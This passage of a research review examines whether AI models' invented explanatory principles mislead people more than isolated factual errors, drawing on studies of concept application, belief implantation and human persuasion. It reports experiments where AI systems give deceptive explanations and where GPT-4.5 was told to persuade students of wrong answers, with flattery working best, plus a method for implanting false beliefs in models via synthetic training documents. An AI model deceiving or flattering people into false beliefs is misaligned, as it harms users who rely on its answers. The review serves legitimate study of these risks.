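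Mancoridis and colleagues contrast this with a person who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way. To test whether models had stable misunderstandings of this kind, the researchers asked them to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether that output fitted the concept. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average, with rates of 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

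Using a concept also takes skills that defining it does not. A model can know what an ABAB scheme is and still be bad at finding rhymes, just as a pupil can know rule B and add the digits wrongly. Some of the failures may therefore come from poor execution rather than from ignoring the definition. But the definitions were true and widely taught, so the models had probably seen many examples of their correct use. A model has no such examples for a principle it has just made up, so there is little reason to expect it to apply that principle more reliably.

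A model's reasons can also stay much the same when its answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a test in which eight models were given documents containing false answers to factual questions, with varying instructions. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The written reasoning in those pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs where the answer stayed the same. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same three facts about the astronomer Tsutomu Seki when it partly accepted a document calling him a politician and when it rejected the document. The measure exaggerates the effect, since two passages about the same subject will resemble each other whatever they conclude. GPT-4o's reasoning did change noticeably with its answer.

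### Accurate predictions without a single law

A model's right answers might make it seem to follow a principle even when no single principle connects them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with the same basic design as a language model on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. All the orbits obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies depends on both masses and the distance between them. The network learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly.

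The researchers then trained the network further to predict forces, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. Three of the formulas left out distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

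The network may not have used the five formulas as laws. A formula search always returns a formula, which may be meaningless if the predictions are poor. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a small version of the task, with ten known force values out of 450 for each of five solar systems. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models can recite Newton's law. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models first had to work out which law was relevant.

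*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, and their network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newtonian forces. Networks of this type can therefore acquire a single general law, but accurate predictions alone don't show that a network has done so.

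### False beliefs implanted by training

Researchers can also train a model to apply a falsehood in its answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 24 falsehoods, which ranged from plausible news to an inverse-cube law of gravity. For each one, they had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the false claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

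One implanted falsehood was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether the models applied it in tasks that did not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimating bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. The models generally relied on the implanted falsehoods in such tasks, but not on the most absurd ones. The false law of gravity affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

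Most of these beliefs also held up when challenged. Telling a model that its recent training had included something false, and that it should reason from first principles, weakened them only slightly. They generally persisted through four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a separate test on Qwen3-32B. The belief in the inverse-cube law was more fragile. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. A model may therefore apply even a trained-in principle in some kinds of answer and not others.

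The experiment probably shows nearly the largest effect a false belief can have. Slocum and colleagues based the training documents on detailed descriptions of a world in which the falsehood was true, and these descriptions included some of the falsehood's implications. When the model seems to apply a principle to new cases, it may therefore sometimes be repeating consequences from the training documents.

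Falsehoods placed in the prompt also spread to related tasks, but the models often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen such beliefs by training a model to treat facts in its prompt as true. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still abandoned the beliefs when challenged over several turns.

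An improvised rule is much like a falsehood in a prompt, because it exists in the text of a conversation and not in what the model has learned. If the comparison holds, the rule should influence later answers in that conversation but not in other conversations. This fits Vipul's exchange with ChatGPT, in which the false claim about "three or more" primes reappeared in the next answer. But this is only one example, and the model could also have repeated the claim because it was prone to the same mistake both times.

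### How far the first premise holds for the model

The argument that frameworks are worse starts from the premise that a false principle gives people false beliefs about new cases. The corresponding claim about models is well supported for falsehoods that their training text repeats many times, though models learn these falsehoods rather than invent them. If a model had learned from many web pages that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, the error would probably affect its answers about Sydney and perhaps about Mars.

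The claim is much weaker for invented principles, because the model has not read thousands of documents that assume they are true. It could still have generalised wrongly from true cases, as a pupil who acquires a bug does. Its answers about 16, 25 and 34 would then all be wrong in the way rule B predicts. None of these experiments tested whether principles that models invented unprompted matched their later answers, so how often models apply such principles is unknown. The explanations that Chen and colleagues forced models to give, and the principle broken in the traffic dilemma, suggest that models often improvise.

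A rule that a model improvises can still reach many people. If the true rules for 3 and 9 make a digit test for 7 seem natural, a model might produce rule B in thousands of separate conversations and still answer correctly that 16 is not divisible by 7. A user who keeps testing new cases with the model may therefore get an answer that contradicts the rule, but a user who applies the rule without the model will not.

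## Whether an explained error persuades more than a bare one

The argument that invented explanatory frameworks are worse than isolated factual errors depends on people believing a false principle more readily than a bare false fact. The closest experiments to a test of this compare an AI's wrong answer with the same answer plus reasons for it. Adding reasons usually leads more people to accept the answer, but the effect ranges from no increase to more than double the number, and on some tasks the reasons help people notice that the answer is wrong.

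### The feeling of understanding

People can't think about every question until they are certain, so they need a sign of when to stop. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021) that the feeling of understanding often serves as that sign. Relying on it is usually sensible, because real understanding tends to produce the feeling. But the feeling can come without understanding, and anyone who can produce it artificially can get people to stop asking questions too early. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories and the scores and rankings that large institutions use.

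Someone who understands a subject can explain new cases quickly and see how they are connected. A conspiracy theory closely resembles this kind of understanding because its followers can use it to explain almost anything in the news. An invented principle may have the same attraction, which a wrong birthday lacks because it doesn't explain anything else. For example, a reader who accepts that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun can immediately explain winter too, and may take that ease as a sign that the principle is right.

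In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues measured a related effect by giving people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. Some explanations were good, while others only restated the finding. Half of the explanations also contained a remark about the brain that explained nothing. For example, one description said that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, and the added remark attributed this to brain circuits involved in self-knowledge. On a scale from −3 to 3, adults with no training in the subject rated the poor explanations an average of −0.73 without the remark and 0.16 with it. The remark barely raised their ratings of the good explanations. Students on a neuroscience course were also swayed, but experts were not.

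Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated the effect in 2015, as did Weisberg's group, which also found that people preferred longer explanations whether or not they mentioned the brain. In 2016, Emily Hopkins and colleagues found a similar effect in other sciences when an explanation mentioned a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. A language model can easily add this kind of detail to any answer. However, Weisberg and colleagues had told their participants that the findings were solid, so the ratings measure how satisfying people found the explanations, not what they would have believed.

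### Why a longer story can seem likelier

Adding detail to a claim can make it seem more probable even though it becomes less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. They described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

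Another of their examples is closer to an explained error. Participants read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked several possible outcomes by likelihood. One group's list included that he had killed an employee. The other group's list included that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police. People ranked the murder as likelier when it came with a motive. Similarly, in 1982, one group of professional forecasters put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the next year at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break at 0.47%.

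Critics have argued that many people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist" when it appears beside "feminist bank teller". That criticism doesn't apply to the murder or forecast questions, because nobody saw both versions. Tversky and Kahneman also found that the error became much rarer on a similar question when they asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description.

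A claim plus its explanation can never be more probable than the claim alone. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a certain herb lowers fever and that, if it does, there is a 50% chance that it works by widening the blood vessels. The chance that both are true is 30%. Even if the reader were certain about the mechanism, it could not exceed 60%.

The reason should still strengthen belief in the claim about fever only if wrong answers come with equally good reasons less often than right ones do. If 90 of 100 right answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones come with a convincing explanation, then 90 of the 120 convincingly explained answers are right, so a convincing explanation raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 75%. If 90 of the wrong answers are convincingly explained too, the chance stays at 50%. Human experts may be closer to the first case, but a language model that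 can write a convincing explanation for almost anything is closer to the second.

A reader can also learn from an explanation by checking it. If the stated mechanism is true and implies the claim, the reader has good reason to believe the claim, whoever made it.

A general principle can never be more probable than any of the verdicts that follow from it, but people sometimes judge otherwise. In 1990 the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues described one such error, the inclusion fallacy. When people learn that robins have some unfamiliar property, they tend to find this stronger evidence that all birds have it than that ostriches do, although ostriches are birds. If people judge a model's answers the same way, a sweeping rule may sometimes seem more likely to be true than a narrow claim about an unusual case.

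The experiments on AI explanations mostly measure belief in the answer alone, not in the answer and the reason together, so a rise in that belief isn't a conjunction fallacy. To tell whether the rise is a mistake, one has to know whether it is as large for wrong answers as for right ones.

### False headlines with reasons attached

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested 1,192 people in the United States. Each participant rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason. GPT-3, a model now several generations old, wrote the reasons by completing "This is TRUE because..."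 or "This is FALSE because...", and the researchers kept the best ones.

Calling a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.71 points on average, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. Calling a true headline false lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a reason lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the reason made the wrong verdict 40% to 50% more effective.

The researchers classed a reason as logically invalid if it could be true without making the verdict true. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 called it true because the organisation was launching a bus tour, but the tour had a different name. People's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the reasons were invalid than when they were valid, so invalid reasons probably added little to the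 bare verdict. For true headlines, validity made no clear difference.

People who were good at resisting tempting wrong answers on reasoning puzzles were not measurably better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason, but they had no objective measure of what people knew.

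For trivia, calling a false statement true raised belief by 1.19 points, more than the verdict and reason together did for headlines. Adding a reason raised it by only another 0.01. Reasons made no statistically significant difference for true trivia statements either. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less convincing. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines, so they may have had little basis for doubting the AI's verdict.

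The trivia questions may also have been less reliable. One of the paper's examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, so the "deceptive" explanation was correct.

The published version, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, gives the same figures for headlines, but its main text presents results only for the 589 people who rated them. The full experiment provides evidence that false reasons make false verdicts more persuasive for headlines, but not for trivia. Anyone who reads only the main text could easily conclude that the effect is general.

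Both versions also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because honest feedback more often agreed with what people already thought. Someone who rated a true headline 4.5 can raise that rating by only half a point after reading an honest explanation.

### Talking people out of right answers

GPT-3's reasons were a sentence or two long, and nobody could reply to them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared a conversation to a bare hint. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions, half of them about physics, and then received an AI's advice on five. The last was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer to it.

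Some students discussed each question for up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to make things up. The others saw one line stating that a certain answer was correct. The conversation persuaded 42% of students to give up their right answer, while the line persuaded 17%.

The experiment also varied whether the AI had been right or wrong on the first four questions, and whether students learned the correct answer after each one. With this feedback, a model that had been wrong all four times persuaded only 21% of students in conversation and 6% with a hint. Without feedback, it persuaded 48% and 16%, so its earlier wrong answers had not made it less persuasive. In an earlier experiment without feedback, a consistently wrong model persuaded 89% of students on a final question they felt unsure about.

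The condition without feedback is closer to ordinary use, since people often ask models about things they cannot quickly check. An invented principle would also do the most damage in this condition.

The 25-percentage-point difference between conversation and hint is probably larger than the effect of reasons alone. A conversation also takes longer and lets the model answer objections and use flattery, which Jones and colleagues found was the tactic most closely associated with success. Because so many of the questions were about physics, GPT-4.5 probably defended some wrong answers with false general principles, but the comparison doesn't separate arguments of that kind from others.

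### More belief or better judgement

Persuasion is harmful only when the answer is wrong. If explanations made people accept many more right answers and slightly more wrong ones, most readers would be better off. The important measure is discernment, a person's ability to accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. The participants were high-school graduates, 25 in each condition. They were given maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them could not solve. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and decided which to accept.

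| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The paper's figures are more favorable to reasoning traces and one-sided arguments than its abstract, which describes them as "persuasive but not informative". An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14 points and of wrong answers by less than 4. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 47.3% with no explanation to 43.9% with an argument and 41.9%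 with a trace, although the paper states that both kinds of explanation increased this share, which it calls "false trust".

The experiment was too small to show whether a one-sided argument changes belief in wrong answers. Each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance. If the judgements were independent, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18.

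A further result fits Nguyen's worry better. People accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time when they said its reasoning trace had helped them understand how it reached that answer, and 36% of the time when they said it had not. The published percentages imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful-seeming traces were wrong, compared with 56% of the others. Answers were therefore somewhat more likely to be right when people found the trace helpful, but this 11-point difference hardly justifies the 51-point difference in acceptance.

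A larger experiment found less benefit. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, fairly persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but none of the explanations made their decisions more accurate. Further analysis suggested that much of the extra trust was in wrong predictions.

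People followed the AI less often when its explanations were written to be extremely persuasive than when they were neutral, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off. If the same applies to invented principles, a calm, technical one may be more dangerous than a dramatic one. Unlike most chatbot users, participants in this experiment learned the right answer after every decision, so they had more opportunity to become suspicious.

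*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people handle an AI's mistakes. In one, an experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers and ask fewer follow-up questions. Cited sources and visible inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

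Explanations can mislead people even about everyday matters. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings of answers to common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. On a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), GPT-4o's arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by about 0.46 points. Arguments for right answers lowered those answers' ratings, by 0.26 points in one set of questions and 0.44 in the other.

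Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect a speaker to say no more than necessary. If someone argues at length that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio, a listener may wonder why the point needs defending. On average, right answers scored about 1.9 points higher than wrong ones when shown without arguments, but only about 1.0 higher when shown with an argument in favour. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, however, so different raters may account for some of the change.

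### Reasons that people can check

Explanations clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in one of three experiments that Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong. When ChatGPT-5 was wrong, students who saw only its answers chose the right one 27.5% of the time, and those who also saw its explanations did so 47.5% of the time. Agreement with its right answers also rose with explanations, from 62.5% to 89.2%.

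The students with explanations got 72.5% of the questions right overall, well above the model's 60%. Explanations written by human experts helped much less, raising accuracy from 48.5% to only 55.5%. With only 20 students in each group, the improvement in correcting the model's errors amounts to 38 answers out of 80 instead of 22. The paper also gives the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, which may be a copying mistake. Even so, the improvement in accuracy is too large to dismiss.

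The improvement probably occurred because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of the explanation against the text, so a bad explanation can reveal a bad answer. Someone reading a headline about a politician can't do this, because the headline doesn't include the facts needed to check the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues had less success with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. People corrected the AI's errors least often, 16.2% of the time, when they saw explanations, although the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. In a separate study of 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy at 48.8% but made people more confident. The researchers suspect that words are a poor way to explain a visual pattern.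 They also used different models for the two kinds of task, so the different results may not be due to the task alone.

In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, the first conversation was always about a question the student had felt sure of. In those conversations, GPT-4.5 changed the student's mind 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 57% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. On questions that students felt unsure about, arguments for the right answer were no more persuasive than arguments for the wrong one. Students seem to have told good arguments from bad ones only when they already knew something to test them against.

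Readers should find it easier to resist an invented principle about a familiar subject than one about tax law or drug interactions, where most of them know nothing that would contradict it.

### Arguments for and against

One possible remedy is to make the model argue against its own answer as well as for it. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw both arguments accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw no explanation (46.9% against 54.2%) and more right ones (67.7% against 60.4%). Showing both arguments was the only kind of explanation that reduced acceptance of wrong answers by more than a few percentage points. But overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with the reasoning trace, so people made as many mistakes as with the trace, though fewer of those mistakes were accepting a wrong answer. That matters when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, as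 it would be with a drug dose.

Palta and colleagues' results were less encouraging. Seeing arguments for and against each answer lowered the ratings of right answers by about 0.7 points and barely changed those of wrong answers, so the difference between them shrank from about 1.9 points to 1.2. People who saw arguments on both sides therefore distinguished right from wrong answers less well than those who saw no arguments, though slightly better than those who saw only an argument in favour.

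The two results are compatible if arguments on both sides help people who don't know the answer and confuse people who do. Palta and colleagues asked about common sense, where nearly everyone has a good idea of the answer. Palod and colleagues chose problems that most participants couldn't solve, and their data also fit this account. When people said they couldn't solve a problem, seeing both arguments raised their accuracy from 46.7% to 56.7%. When they said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80.0% with no explanation and 61.5% with both arguments. The last two figures come from small groups, so the pattern is only suggestive.

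A model can also write a false argument against a true principle. The remedy works best if the weaker side sounds weaker, but a fluent model may make both sound equally good.

### A principle against a fact of the same length

Nearly all of these experiments compare an answer with reasons to one without. The explained answers are longer, contain more technical terms and make the AI seem more knowledgeable. Any of these differences could raise belief, as Weisberg's results on length and neuroscience suggest. None of the experiments compares a general principle with a particular fact of the same length, stated with the same confidence. Many of GPT-3's reasons for false headlines were themselves isolated errors, such as an invented remark by a politician.

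Style affects how true a message seems, even when the arguments are the same. *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read* reports four experiments comparing messages by GPT-4o with messages by ordinary people. Readers found GPT-4o's messages easier to read and more likely to be true, although the human messages were simpler by an objective measure. The preference remained when the researchers matched both the objective reading difficulty and the arguments. A fair comparison between a principle and a fact therefore has to measure how easy readers find each one, because counting words and syllables would miss the difference.

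A suitable experiment could ask whether a certain glue will hold at −20°C, when in fact it will not. Every participant would see the same wrong answer, "Yes, it will hold", in one of four versions:

- The bare version would contain only the answer.
- The filler version would add, "The manufacturer sells it in tubes of two different sizes."
- The particular version would add, "The manufacturer tested it at that temperature and it held."
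- The principle version would add, "Any glue that sets by heating stays strong when cold."

The three added sentences have ten words each, and the last two are invented. If the glue sets by heating, both invented sentences support the answer, but only the principle has implications for other glues. Comparing the filler version with the bare one would show the effect of length. Comparing the particular version with the filler would show the effect of a relevant reason, and comparing the principle with the particular version would show whether a general reason persuades people more than a particular one.

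The experiment would need dozens of such questions on subjects that most participants can't check, and an equal number of right answers with true reasons, so that the researchers could measure discernment as well as belief. Participants should not learn the correct answers during the experiment. The researchers should also ask whether participants believe the added sentence itself, because someone might accept the answer about this glue without accepting the claim about every other glue.

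To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in belief from 50% to 55%, a study would need nearly 1,600 independent judgements of wrong answers for each version, about 16 times as many as Palod and colleagues had. Repeated judgements by the same person are not fully independent, so a study that used them would need more.

A small difference in persuasion would matter less than how often people apply a false principle to new cases. If 54 of 100 readers believed a false bare fact and 58 of 100 believed a false principle, roughly Palod and colleagues' rates for wrong answers without and with an argument, the principle would mislead 4 more people. If each of those 58 then drew one further false conclusion from the principle, that would add 58 false beliefs.

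A made-up general principle might persuade fewer people on first reading than a made-up test result. A report of a successful test sounds like direct evidence, and most people can't check it, but a claim about all glues that set by heating might remind them of a repair that came apart in a freezer.

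## How people carry a false principle to new cases and keep it after correction

The harm a false principle does depends largely on whether people who accept it apply it to new cases or forget it, and whether they drop it when corrected. Psychologists have studied both questions for decades, but most of the studies didn't involve AI, and in many the participants worked out the principle for themselves.

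### Finding a pattern and missing the exceptions

In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, called Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, so anyone who memorised the colours could sort all ten correctly. The types also followed a pattern, with Daxes suited to cold climates and Kezes to hot ones. This pattern always held for half the participants, but for the rest it was wrong about two vehicles in each round of ten, making it about as accurate as rule B, the false digit test for 7, is on the first hundred numbers.

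After each guess, participants saw the right answer. Some then had to explain why the vehicle might be of that type, while the others said aloud whatever they were thinking. Both groups repeated the set until they got all ten right or had gone through it 15 times. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained never sorted all ten correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers knew the climate clues better and the colours worse. When the pattern had no exceptions, explaining did no harm and may have helped a little.

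In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. A name or photograph always identified the person, while age and personality each predicted the answer for eight of the ten. This time the comparison group knew they would have to explain the behaviour later, so both groups had the same reason to expect a pattern. When the pattern had exceptions, those who explained as they went along made more errors, by about half a standard deviation. They did especially badly on the exceptions, even in the fifth and final round, after seeing the right answer every time.

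The result was weaker in an earlier version with 188 people, reported in *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2011). Explainers tended to make more errors on the exceptions in the first two rounds, but this could have been chance (p = 0.085). The difference shrank with practice and was absent from the final tests. Frequent feedback may therefore gradually remove the effect, but chatbot users seldom get such feedback.

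Williams and colleagues had predicted the effect from theories like Kitcher's, which hold that explaining something means fitting it into a broad pattern. Their participants held on to a pattern that supplied reasons even as they encountered more exceptions. A reader who treats 91 as an exception to rule B does much the same.

Overgeneralising is not always a mistake, though. Someone who has memorised ten colours cannot use them to classify an eleventh vehicle, whereas the climate pattern would probably give the right answer four times in five. The participants also had to produce explanations themselves, and reading an explanation may not prompt the same search for patterns.

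### Errors that people learn from an AI

People can also pick up a general error from an AI that never states one. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants looked at pictures of tissue samples made of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease. Half had learned beforehand that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the others had learned that it was positive if most were light. Some then classified 60 samples with the help of a simulated AI, which labelled each one "positive" or "negative". The AI was right about 50 samples and wrong about the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

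Participants then worked without the AI. They saw more samples with 40% dark cells and a new kind, half dark and half light, for which the rule gave no answer. Vicente and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with medical students. The table compares the unaided answers of people who had and had not already worked with the AI.

| Experiment | Participants | Errors on samples with 40% dark cells: after AI / no AI | Half-and-half samples judged the AI's way: after AI / no AI |
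|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, Experiment 2 | 199 | 18% / 5% | 58% / 43% |
| Vicente and Matute, Experiment 3 | 197 | 33% / 7% | 74% / 53% |
| Vicente and colleagues | 86 | 26% / 1% | 76% / 39% |

The task was easy, since people made few errors without the AI. In Experiment 2, more than half of the people who had used the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes. Many of them copied its error anyway, and the error spread to samples on which the AI had never given advice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a different task, in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They changed their answer about a third of the time when an AI disagreed. Vicente and colleagues cite that research as further evidence that people take on an AI's bias.

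Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether warnings reduce these errors. In their third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning later misclassified 24% of the critical samples when working alone. The figure was 15% for people who had read that AI can be biased and wrong, and 6% for people who had never had the AI's help. The difference between 24% and 15% was not statistically significant, although a similar warning had clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. Warnings did not measurably reduce the spread of errors to half-and-half samples in either of the first two experiments.

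*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about saying that these people learned a false principle: the AI's error amounts to a shifted threshold. Someone who has come to call a sample positive at 40% dark cells instead of just over 50% will get the critical samples wrong and call the half-and-half ones positive too, without necessarily believing anything they could put into words.

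These results both support and weaken the argument that frameworks are worse than wrong facts. They show that people can carry an AI's error to new cases when they no longer have the AI's help. But the AI gave only verdicts and stated no principle, so a consistent run of wrong answers about similar cases can be enough to spread an error.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Vicente and Matute's experiments don't test correction, because nobody told the participants that the AI's labels were wrong. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) ran the classic experiments on what happens when people learn that their evidence was worthless, reported in *Perseverance of Social Theories*. They gave Stanford students booklets containing two short, invented case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful firefighter. Each case study included the man's choices between a risky and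 a cautious option in five dilemmas. In half the booklets the successful man preferred risks, and in the other half he avoided them.

In the second experiment, some of the 60 students wrote an explanation of the link they had found. Most of the students then read in a debriefing that the researchers had made up both men's answers and records, and had randomly chosen which version each student would read. Everyone then gave their own opinion about the true link between risk-taking and success. For one measure, they predicted whether four new trainees would succeed, given some background details and one answer to a dilemma. This is close to a direct test of whether people apply a principle to new cases.

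The table shows the difference between the two groups' opinions, calculated as the average score of students whose successful firefighter took risks minus that of students whose successful firefighter avoided them. If the debriefing had worked perfectly, the differences in the last two columns would be about zero.

| Measure | No debriefing, no explanation | Debriefing after writing an explanation | Debriefing, no explanation |
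|---|---|---|---|
| Risky answers expected from good firefighters minus bad ones (percentage points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| The same, for five new dilemmas | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predictions for four new trainees (largest possible difference 8) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Students who had written an explanation kept about three-quarters of the effect on their predictions for new trainees, while the other students kept about 15%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the more abstract measures, even students who had written no explanation kept nearly half. Each group had only ten students, so the individual figures are imprecise, but explaining significantly increased persistence when the researchers combined the three measures.

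In an earlier experiment with 70 students, everyone who read the case studies wrote an explanation. Anderson and colleagues noticed afterwards that some students gave a general reason, for instance that fighting fires requires a willingness to take risks, while others only restated what the two men had answered. Those who gave a general reason kept more of their belief after the debriefing. This is the most direct evidence that a principle outlasts a particular fact, but it is only a correlation, which was weaker and not significant in the second experiment.

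Anderson and colleagues think explanations make beliefs persist because the explanations no longer depend on the evidence that prompted them. A student who has imagined a bold firefighter rushing into a burning building while a timid one stands outside still finds the link between risk-taking and success plausible without the case studies. The students understood and believed the debriefing, but thought it had little bearing on whether the link was real. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker warned the researchers that their experiment would fail, because nobody could be convinced that the link ran the other way.

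Anderson and colleagues accept that an individual student who found good reasons for the belief should keep it, and thinking about firefighting may have reminded students of reasons that did not depend on the case studies. But a randomly assigned booklet had determined which reasons came to mind, and the two groups ended up with opposite opinions, which can't both be right.

The debriefing also differed from an ordinary correction because participants learned that the evidence was worthless but weren't told that the link was false. The nearest equivalent for a user of a language model is discovering that the study it cited for a principle doesn't exist. Anderson and colleagues' results suggest that this discovery may do little to weaken the user's belief in the principle, especially if the user has already thought of reasons why it would be true.

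One proposed remedy is to ask people to explain why the opposite might be true. Anderson tested this in 1982 and found that it reduced people's tendency to keep a false belief after correction. The method resembles showing readers arguments for and against an answer, and it probably has the same weakness, because someone who knows little about a subject may find it as easy to argue for the false side as for the true one.

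### Leaving a gap or filling it

Flatly contradicting a claim can also fail. The standard demonstration uses a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave different versions to 81 students. In most versions, someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet near where the fire began. Some of the students who read this later learned that the report was mistaken and the closet had been empty. All the students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

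Students who read about the paint and gas and never saw a correction made an average of 4.32 inferences that fitted the claim. Those who read that the closet was empty made 4.14, although 95% of them remembered the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. A third group, who read the same correction along with evidence of arson, made 2.60, close to the 2.10 made by students who had read about arson but never about paint or gas. But the third group still mentioned the paint and gas directly almost as often as students who had seen no correction (3.25 times against 3.47).

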